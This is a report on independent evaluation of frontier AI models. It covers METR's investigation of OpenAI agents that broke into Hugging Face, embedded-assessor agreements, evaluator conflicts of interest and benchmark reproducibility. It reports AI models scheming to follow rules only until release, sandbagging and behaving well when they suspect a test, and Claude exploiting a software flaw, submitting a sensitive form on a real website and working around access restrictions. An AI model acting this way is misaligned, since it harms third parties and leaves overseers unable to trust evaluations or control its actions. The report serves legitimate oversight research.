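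OpenAI had planned for two days. It invited the investigators back twice, once to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and once to give them a more complete set of transcripts. The extra visits allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

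Under these terms, the investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues add that they could not query the main model involved. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

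The investigation seems strong as a reconstruction of what the agents did, because METR had the agents' messages and reasoning and was able to get missing data. It explains much less about why OpenAI's models were inclined to do this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

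OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 didn't even require the break-in to be reported. Goyal and colleagues say the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had stopped giving access after the first two days, METR would have had to publish what it could from an incomplete set of transcripts.

### Is a finished model too late to test?

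Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before its release could not have prevented the break-in, because the problem arose before that stage. Some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Apollo adds that a vendor's staff may use a dangerous model internally for a long time before the public gets it, and that many risks depend on the vendor's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every use. An evaluator can't learn about those procedures by prompting the model.

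Apollo is most concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A test of the finished model can miss scheming if the model chooses carefully when to misbehave and evaluators can't follow its reasoning.

Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its chain of thought that it will follow the rules only until its release. The developers notice and train it on examples of better reasoning. The finished model no longer writes such things, but it may still have the plan and have only stopped writing it down. An evaluator who has the earlier checkpoint and a record of the developers' response knows to check for this, but would have no reason to suspect it from the finished model alone.

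Apollo suggests that vendors gradually give evaluators access to their training runs. Vendors could start by running an evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints and returning the transcripts. Later, evaluators would inspect the training data and the tasks the model was rewarded for. Vendors would also share a log of the problems they noticed and what they changed in response. Apollo thinks the log would be easier to share than the data, because a vendor can redact it. This can all happen during training, so it need not delay a release the way a long test of the finished model would.

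The argument depends on whether scheming is easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but says it is very uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a model scheme in this sustained way outside an experiment. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself. The case for earlier access is stronger for misbehaviour that people have already seen. But an evaluator inside OpenAI in July would have noticed the message board only by reading the right transcripts or hearing about it from someone who had.

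### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

Vendors had given outsiders access to unreleased models before the break-in. In a trial that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After the break-in, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

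Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities for such work. It said assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and check its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it has a given risk under control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI expected to divide the work among several assessors. It also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

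OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four agreements on November 16.

| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and some staff |
| Goodfire | Help to monitor and debug training | The internal workings of models |
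| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |

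Apollo has four months, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks from early December, with a deeper assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each member of the lab's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

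Transluce has "employee-like access" but faces limits on what it can publish. It controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models often deceived its users, it would report this to the board's committee but not to the public.

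Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish without OpenAI's attestation, or formal confirmation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes a further rule that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

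These terms are better than the ones OpenAI described in 2025. Sample contracts from that time required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the agreement's terms as confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the new agreement. That right lets readers find out where the gaps are, even if not what OpenAI removed.

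### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI says it is giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that each assessor's scope was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee worried about a model may not want the company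 to know about the conversation.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The agreements may still be a reasonable first step. A team that studies one training run closely could learn more about it than a team with access to the whole company but no particular question to answer.

The narrow scope limits what Apollo can conclude. One claim it has to check is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A single example would disprove this, but Apollo would have to examine a broad range of internal use to support it. By December 4, Apollo was saying that the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that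 OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If Apollo's reports find no subversion, that finding will apply only to the part Apollo saw.

### When a regulator can insist

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. It can do this when a vendor's documents aren't enough to show whether the vendor complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, and fine vendors that refuse access. Unlike OpenAI in its November agreements, a vendor facing such a request can't choose the evaluators.

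The Act doesn't specify whether "technical means" include training checkpoints or internal monitoring records. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators of general-purpose models need more than black-box access to uncover hidden risks and check compliance, and they describe safeguards for providing that access remotely. The Act's rules for these models also mainly cover those that a vendor has put on the EU market. A model that a vendor uses only internally, like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack, may therefore fall outside the Commission's authority.

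## Judging whether the evaluator is independent

An evaluator with all the access it needs can still have reasons to go easy on a vendor. It may want another contract, its staff may hope for jobs at the vendor, or the vendor may be able to end its access after an unwelcome finding. Readers of a test report can often find out how much power the vendor had over the evaluators, even though they can't know what the evaluators were thinking.

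### Five questions to ask

- Who chose the test? A vendor that picks the tasks or the scoring rule can pick ones that suit its model.
- Who paid for it, and do the two sides have other business together?
- Who controls the infrastructure, meaning the computers, the access to the model and the scoring software?
- Who decides what the public gets to read?
- Who can end the arrangement, and what would the evaluator lose?

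The vendor will nearly always be the answer to at least one of these questions, because only the vendor can grant access to a model it keeps on its own machines. Readers have more reason to worry when the vendor is the answer to four or five, or when the report omits the answers.

The bank should ask the same questions about its own arrangements. If it hires a firm to test its assistant and shows the result to its regulator, the bank itself chose the tester, paid the fee and wants a good score. It may also have no right to test the product at all. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes a law school that nearly missed a clause in an AI company's licence that forbade any "test or review" of the product.

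Most reports give readers too little information to judge whether the evaluator is independent. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on advanced models that vendors and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. Only three gave details of how the auditors were selected, of conflicts of interest or of contracts, and even those details mostly concerned the people hired to provide a human score for comparison. Seven specified the auditors' access and resources. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a standard form that covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

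The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that nobody reviewed could still get full marks on review by explaining why. A card can also contain false statements, but it makes omissions easy to spot. Practice has improved since 2025. Apollo and Transluce both published a good deal about the terms of their November agreements with OpenAI.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would be hard to reconcile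 with the time condition.

No official rule specifies how independent an evaluator must be. The EU's code of practice calls for "independent" evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications they should have and how independent they should be.

### Writing a test and running it

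In July 2025, government institutes from the network now called NAAIMES tested AI agents in a joint exercise led by Singapore and the UK. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. According to the published reports, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own tools.

Adan and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Kenya had some design authority but, as far as the records show, no infrastructure authority.

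The difference matters when somebody doubts a score. In an earlier exercise, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. If an automated judge passed such a reply because of the disclaimer, a Kenyan researcher would probably notice, but would have to ask the lead institute to change the judge and rerun the test. In the 2025 exercise, automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to catch the mistakes had little control over the scoring.

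Money alone doesn't explain the split. Adan and colleagues coded the role of all ten member institutes in three joint exercises. The lead institutes ran the models every time, while Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any of the exercises. Canada may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis, and the reports may also leave out some of what the other institutes did.

The same study covers twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on someone else's infrastructure were rated no higher than "partial" for independence. Only two projects, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, were rated "high", and both controlled the design and the infrastructure. The study acknowledges that this result partly follows from its definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

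Its coding rule is still useful. A research grant counts as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Free credits from a provider count as only partial control. METR refuses payment from vendors but accepts free model use, so by that rule it is more dependent than "takes no payment" suggests. A quick check of any evaluator's independence is whether it could repeat the test next month without asking anyone's permission.

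### Anthropic hires Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Reuters combined the two amounts in its headline, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). The money is for building up evaluation capacity, so the $2 billion is not Accenture's fee.

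Anthropic argues that evaluators with access comparable to an employee's can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The company chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that outside evaluators only make its accountability "more verifiable".

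Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet. This is a fair description of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the first evaluator had to be a company that does so much other business with Anthropic.

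In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Suppose Faculty's evaluators find that Claude sometimes hides mistakes in the code it writes. Accenture would want to know, since its own programmers use the tool. But its consultants have been recommending Claude to clients, so it would have less reason to want the finding published. Paying for the evaluation from a government fund wouldn't remove that conflict.

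The table compares what is known about this arrangement with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Question | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | The broad areas are public, but many details are still open | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance |
| Who paid? | Anthropic, which also has a large partnership with Accenture | METR took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 in free model use |
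| Who controls the infrastructure? | Anthropic, which promises access comparable to an employee's | OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts |
| Who may publish? | No standard exists yet for how embedded evaluators report | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Who can end it? | Probably Anthropic, as the paying client | OpenAI, which gave access voluntarily |

METR is more financially independent than Accenture. Accenture may have better access and certainly has more time, which could matter more than financial independence for finding a fault that takes months to notice. But until Anthropic and Accenture settle how the findings will reach the public, an outsider has little reason to treat a clean report from Accenture as much stronger evidence than one from Anthropic.

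### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the same day. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks vendors to:

- use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings
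- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public
- let evaluators publish their methods, terms and findings, with time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of their funding
- give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because of its partnership with Anthropic. The direct payment is harder to judge. The letter allows a vendor to pay an evaluator if the amount doesn't depend on the result and the evaluator can be confident of keeping its funding after a critical report. A five-year commitment that Anthropic couldn't cancel would do much to provide that confidence, but a contract renewed every year would not. Anthropic's promise on access closely matches the letter. OpenAI's agreements do better on the number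 of evaluators, but its right to ask for redactions of "other non-public information" is broader than the letter would allow.

The signatories have interests too, since they include the heads of Vals AI, Artificial Analysis and Meridian Labs, all signing in a personal capacity. A rule against other significant business with a client favours specialist evaluators over consulting firms, which usually do many kinds of business with each client. The rule is still sensible, and financial auditors face similar limits on selling consulting to the companies they audit.

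### Are the Forum's own members independent?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies the letter's first condition to the organisations behind it. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a charitable funder of AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

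Under METR's own policy on conflicts, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks an outsider would, and suggests imagining the same pattern with oil companies, a charity funded by oil money, and an environmental inspector funded by the charity. He expects people to reply that the donors have given away their shares or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the problem lies in the structure, and that public trust depends on how the structure looks as well as on whether anyone abuses it.

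People involved in the Forum did get in touch, and pointed to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, finds five gaps in the standard:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators have to disclose that a competitor of the vendor owns them, but no rule expressly forbids a competitor from controlling them.
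- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.
- Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He illustrates them with an invented founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones.

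Bak-Coleman documents real ties, but his first post gives no case in which one changed a finding. Some ties are also hard to avoid. Anthropic told NTIA that most people skilled in red teaming worked at private AI labs, so banning former lab staff would exclude many people who know how to do the work. A former employee may also judge an old employer more harshly than a stranger would. Shared donors are a weaker influence than a direct fee, because a charity that funds METR has no obvious way to profit from one lenient report.

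Job offers and future access are more serious, since the reward or punishment would reach the evaluators themselves. To address job offers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a waiting period before people can move between vendors and auditors in either direction. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that vendors can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and disclosure of all auditors' financial relationships. Several contributors work for the evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they helped write proposals that would restrict their own careers.

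No disclosure rule can fix an evaluator's dependence on future access as long as the evaluator knows that the vendor is free to invite someone else next time. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* claims that this kind of organisation sometimes even has reasons to side with AI companies against regulation. The Forum's letter is some evidence to the contrary, because in it the Forum asks for conditions like its own to be codified and enforced. A legal right of access, such as the one the European Commission has under the AI Act, would do more to solve the problem than any promise from the evaluator.

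### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment changes an auditor's findings comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluters had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left about half in the old system. For the rest they made several changes together:

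- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random selection of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest people.

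Central payment would be easy to apply to language models. Vendors could pay into a fund that hires the evaluators, and nothing about the technology prevents this. Random assignment is harder because it needs several qualified candidates for each job. If only two organisations can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, each can expect to evaluate the same vendor again soon, even if assignments are random.

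Rechecks would work for some tests and not for others. A second technician can measure the soot in a chimney the same way the first did, but an exact rerun of a model test is often hard to arrange. Regrading saved transcripts is easier. Suppose an evaluator grades 50 transcripts and wrongly passes 10 of them, and a second team regrades five chosen at random. The second team has a 69% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the evaluator wrongly passed only one, the chance is 10%. Random rechecks are therefore good at catching an evaluator who is consistently lenient but poor at catching one who hides a single alarming result, which may be the result that matters in a safety evaluation.

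Gujarat also had a regulator that could require an audit. In most countries, a vendor that dislikes the central fund's choice of evaluator can refuse it access. The researchers made their changes together, so the experiment can't show that central payment alone would have made the auditors honest. A vendor that adopts central payment without the rechecks should not expect the full 80%.

### Who else could pay

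| Who pays | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Money is available now | The evaluator may want repeat business |
| An insurer | The payer loses money if the evaluator misses an insured harm | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
| A levy on all vendors | One vendor can't punish an evaluator by withholding its fee | Vendors may press together for a gentle fund |
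| The government | The evaluator needs no commercial client | Budgets and politics change, and a government may favour its own country's vendors |

An insurer's losses are limited to what its policy covers. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, a harm of $10 billion costs the insurer no more than a harm of $100 million. The insurer would therefore have good reason to test whether the bank's assistant leaks account data, but much less reason to test for a catastrophe. Insurers also may not want to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about excluding those risks from their policies.

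A levy comes closest to the Gujarat scheme. If the six companies in the White House agreement each paid $20 million a year into a fund, it would have $120 million a year to spend on evaluators that the vendors had not chosen. The result would depend on who ran the fund. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest a central body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work, modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. The US system polices the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because listed companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors.

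NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* favours more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming, including money for research, data and computing power. It also calls for the government to build up its own ability to run evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can pay for skilled evaluators. But public money doesn't by itself give evaluators access to a vendor's models, and an institute that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the vendors too.

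Until a levy or a public fund exists, a vendor could get part of the benefit by putting several years' fees into an account that it can't withdraw from after a bad report. This would cost no more than paying every year. But the vendor would still choose the evaluator, so the arrangement would fail on the first of the five questions.

### Rankings and private benchmarks

The bank is more likely to use a public ranking than an embedded evaluator's report, and rankings have conflicts of interest too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and now belongs to the company Arena. They found that a few vendors could test many private versions of a model and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

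Arena replied that since March 2024 it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models, and that any vendor could submit as many models as it liked. It said it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't use, and it did not think one vendor's choice to run more tests was unfair to the others. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells models that compete in the same ranking, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

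Even if every vendor has the same right to test, those that test more get higher scores. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70, and random error in the measured scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, so the vendor can publish a score of about 73 (70 + 1.54 × 2) without having improved the model.

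| Versions tested | Average of the best score, if every true score is 70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 73.1 |
| 27 | 74.0 |

Now suppose a rival's model has a true score of 72 and the rival tests it once. The best of the ten weaker versions will beat it about two times in three if the errors are normally distributed and independent. Votes from different users come close to meeting that assumption. On a fixed list of questions, similar versions tend to get the same items right by luck, so the inflation is smaller. If the ten versions really differ, part of the winner's lead will also be real.

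The ranking's operators can easily fix this by discarding the scores from private testing and measuring the chosen version again after release. The new score would average 70, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. If they keep the old votes and add new ones, the score will move toward 70 only slowly. The bank can apply the same fix by running its own tests on the two or three top-ranked models.

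A private benchmark is only useful if vendors can't see the questions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had not disclosed until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check, and vendors without the same access had good reason to complain.

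Companies that make private tests need customers, and model vendors are among the most likely buyers. A company such as Vals AI, which sells private tests and also publishes rankings, would have a conflict of interest whenever it ranked a client, because it could lose a contract by ranking that client last. But its rankings also advertise the rest of its business, and they would lose that value if the company became known for selling good scores. Before relying on a private benchmark, the bank should ask which of the ranked vendors are clients, who has seen the questions, and how many unpublished versions each vendor was allowed to test.

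## Judging how mature the tools are and whether findings are acted on

An independent evaluator can still produce a score that nobody else can reproduce, or a warning that the vendor ignores. People who call evaluation tools "mature" may mean only that the software works. Five questions allow a more complete assessment.

| Question | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does somebody maintain the software? | Yes, for the main tools |
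| Can other people repeat the results? | Customers can repeat their own tests, but most published results omit settings that a repeat would need |
| Can a reader compare two scores? | Usually only if one organisation ran both tests in the same way |
| Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Fairly well for ordinary mistakes, if the customer checks against live conversations; poorly for a model that may notice the test |
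| Do findings lead to action? | Sometimes, but outsiders can rarely confirm it |

The tools are much more mature as software than as measurements. Most of the tools a bank would consider get regular updates, and several kept working after a change of owner. But two well-maintained scanners can report very different failure rates for the same assistant, and a model judge can run without an error message while missing most of the failures. Releases that fix crashes can't make 200 test questions resemble the ones people will ask next month.

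### Most published results leave out the settings

According to AISI, the ten members of NAAIMES agree in principle that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. They like the idea of a standard report template, but industry and government participants could not agree on how flexible it should be.

*Evaluation Cards* shows how far practice falls short. The researchers reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who run or rely on evaluations to work out what a report should contain. They then collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their software matched different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and traced each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric. For example, it traced a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH" to Artificial Analysis' result for one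 part of a smaller test, MATH-500.

For each score, the software checked whether the source gave the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. For tests of agents, it also checked for the harness, the plan for the run and the limits on it. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum length was missing for 95.6%, which matters because a model that reasons at length can fail a question only because the harness cut it off. No agent result included both the plan and the limits. The check ignored random seeds and hardware, so even a result with a complete entry might not be exactly reproducible.

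Vendors disclosed less than third parties did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both had published a result, third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and vendors reported none.

The researchers also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 items, such as its purpose and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three of the 28 items. This probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented. Much of the information came from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark with a thorough paper could still score badly because nobody had linked the paper to the database. Some of the settings counted as missing may also be recorded elsewhere, since a ranking site often shows only a score and leaves the details to another page. A reader who sees only the ranking still lacks those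 settings, but a determined researcher might find them, so the 96.5% isn't quite the share of results that such a researcher would fail to repeat.

### Two scores for the same model

Readers can rarely compare a score with one reported by another party. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 181 cases, different organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

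Some of those gaps are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation. Suppose two organisations run the same model on the same 100 tasks with identical settings. The model has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 60. The two scores will differ by more than five points about 22% of the time. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a gap that size would almost certainly come from a difference in set-up.

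Independent results are also unevenly spread. Vendors were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Although outsiders run public safety benchmarks, vendors mostly cite their own tests when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that vendors publish about new models, and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear across vendors, and some receive money from the vendors they help to evaluate.

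Even one vendor's scores over time can be hard to compare. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, was long the most quoted benchmark for new coding models. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then went back to five runs for Opus 4.7. Among other vendors, OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks, and Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3.

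These changes don't all matter equally. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, but dropping tasks can shift it. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%, but it would score 400/477, or 83.9%, on OpenAI's subset if the 23 omitted tasks were all ones it failed. Turning reasoning on could easily change the score by more than that, and readers can't calculate a correction for it afterwards.

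One proposed remedy is for outside organisations to run the benchmarks that vendors announce at launch. A vendor would submit a near-final model at least a week before release and name the tests it wants. The outside organisation would run every model with the same set-up and publish the scores on launch day. If the vendor thought its model did better with particular tools, the organisation could also test the model with those tools and publish both scores. In the meantime, vendors could agree on shared settings.

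Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997, is the example to follow for mature testing that companies act on. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, but unlike most model vendors, it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

The proposal would fix a real problem fairly cheaply, but it has two weak points. Somebody has to check that the tested model is the one customers later get, which is hard to do from the outside, and vendors have to want to take part. Supporters hope that once one vendor joins, the others' refusal will look suspicious. This is the unraveling argument again, and it relies on the same doubtful assumptions about what buyers infer from silence. Large customers could put more pressure on vendors by refusing to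 sign contracts for models without an outside score.

### Models that notice the test

A score can be repeatable and comparable but still be a poor predictor of what the model does after release. One reason is that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes. NAAIMES members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but they haven't settled how.

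The bank can measure how well its test predicts ordinary mistakes by having people grade a random sample of live conversations after launch and comparing the result with the test score. Suppose the assistant passed 96 of 100 test tasks but only 176 of 200 live conversations (88%). The gap is 8 points with a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be luck. Either the test was too easy or users are asking about things it left out, and the bank can find out which by reading the 24 failed conversations.

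Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, whether it leads the model to behave better than usual or to hide what it can do (sandbagging). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 96% of results in which the model suspected a test may still be useful. The model was right that it was being tested, and considering a possibility is different from acting on it. The value of these results depends on whether the model is equally suspicious in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases. It always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't.

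| Share of real conversations in which it suspects a test | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

The test result is the same in every row, but the true rate in the bottom row is 24 times as high as in the top one. An evaluator who knows only that the model's outputs express suspicion in tests cannot tell which row applies. The vendor could narrow this down by counting how often the same suspicion appears in outputs from ordinary use, where the vendor's contracts allow it to inspect them.

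Even that count depends on the model writing its suspicion down. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. IAPS worries that competition may push vendors towards designs without readable reasoning. AISI also finds that several properties that let people monitor a model are weakening. If the 96% fell to 20% in next year's models, that could be good news, or the models could have stopped writing down what they suspect.

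A model's ability to recognize a test matters less to a bank testing card cancellations than to an evaluator looking for sabotage, because a model that cancels the wrong card has usually misread the rules rather than deliberately chosen when to misbehave. Still, mock records full of accounts named "Test User 1" give the model a needless reason to suspect a test. Real conversations with the names and numbers changed make better test cases.

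### Tests that reach real websites

A mature test should also do no harm while it runs. In 2026 several did some. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
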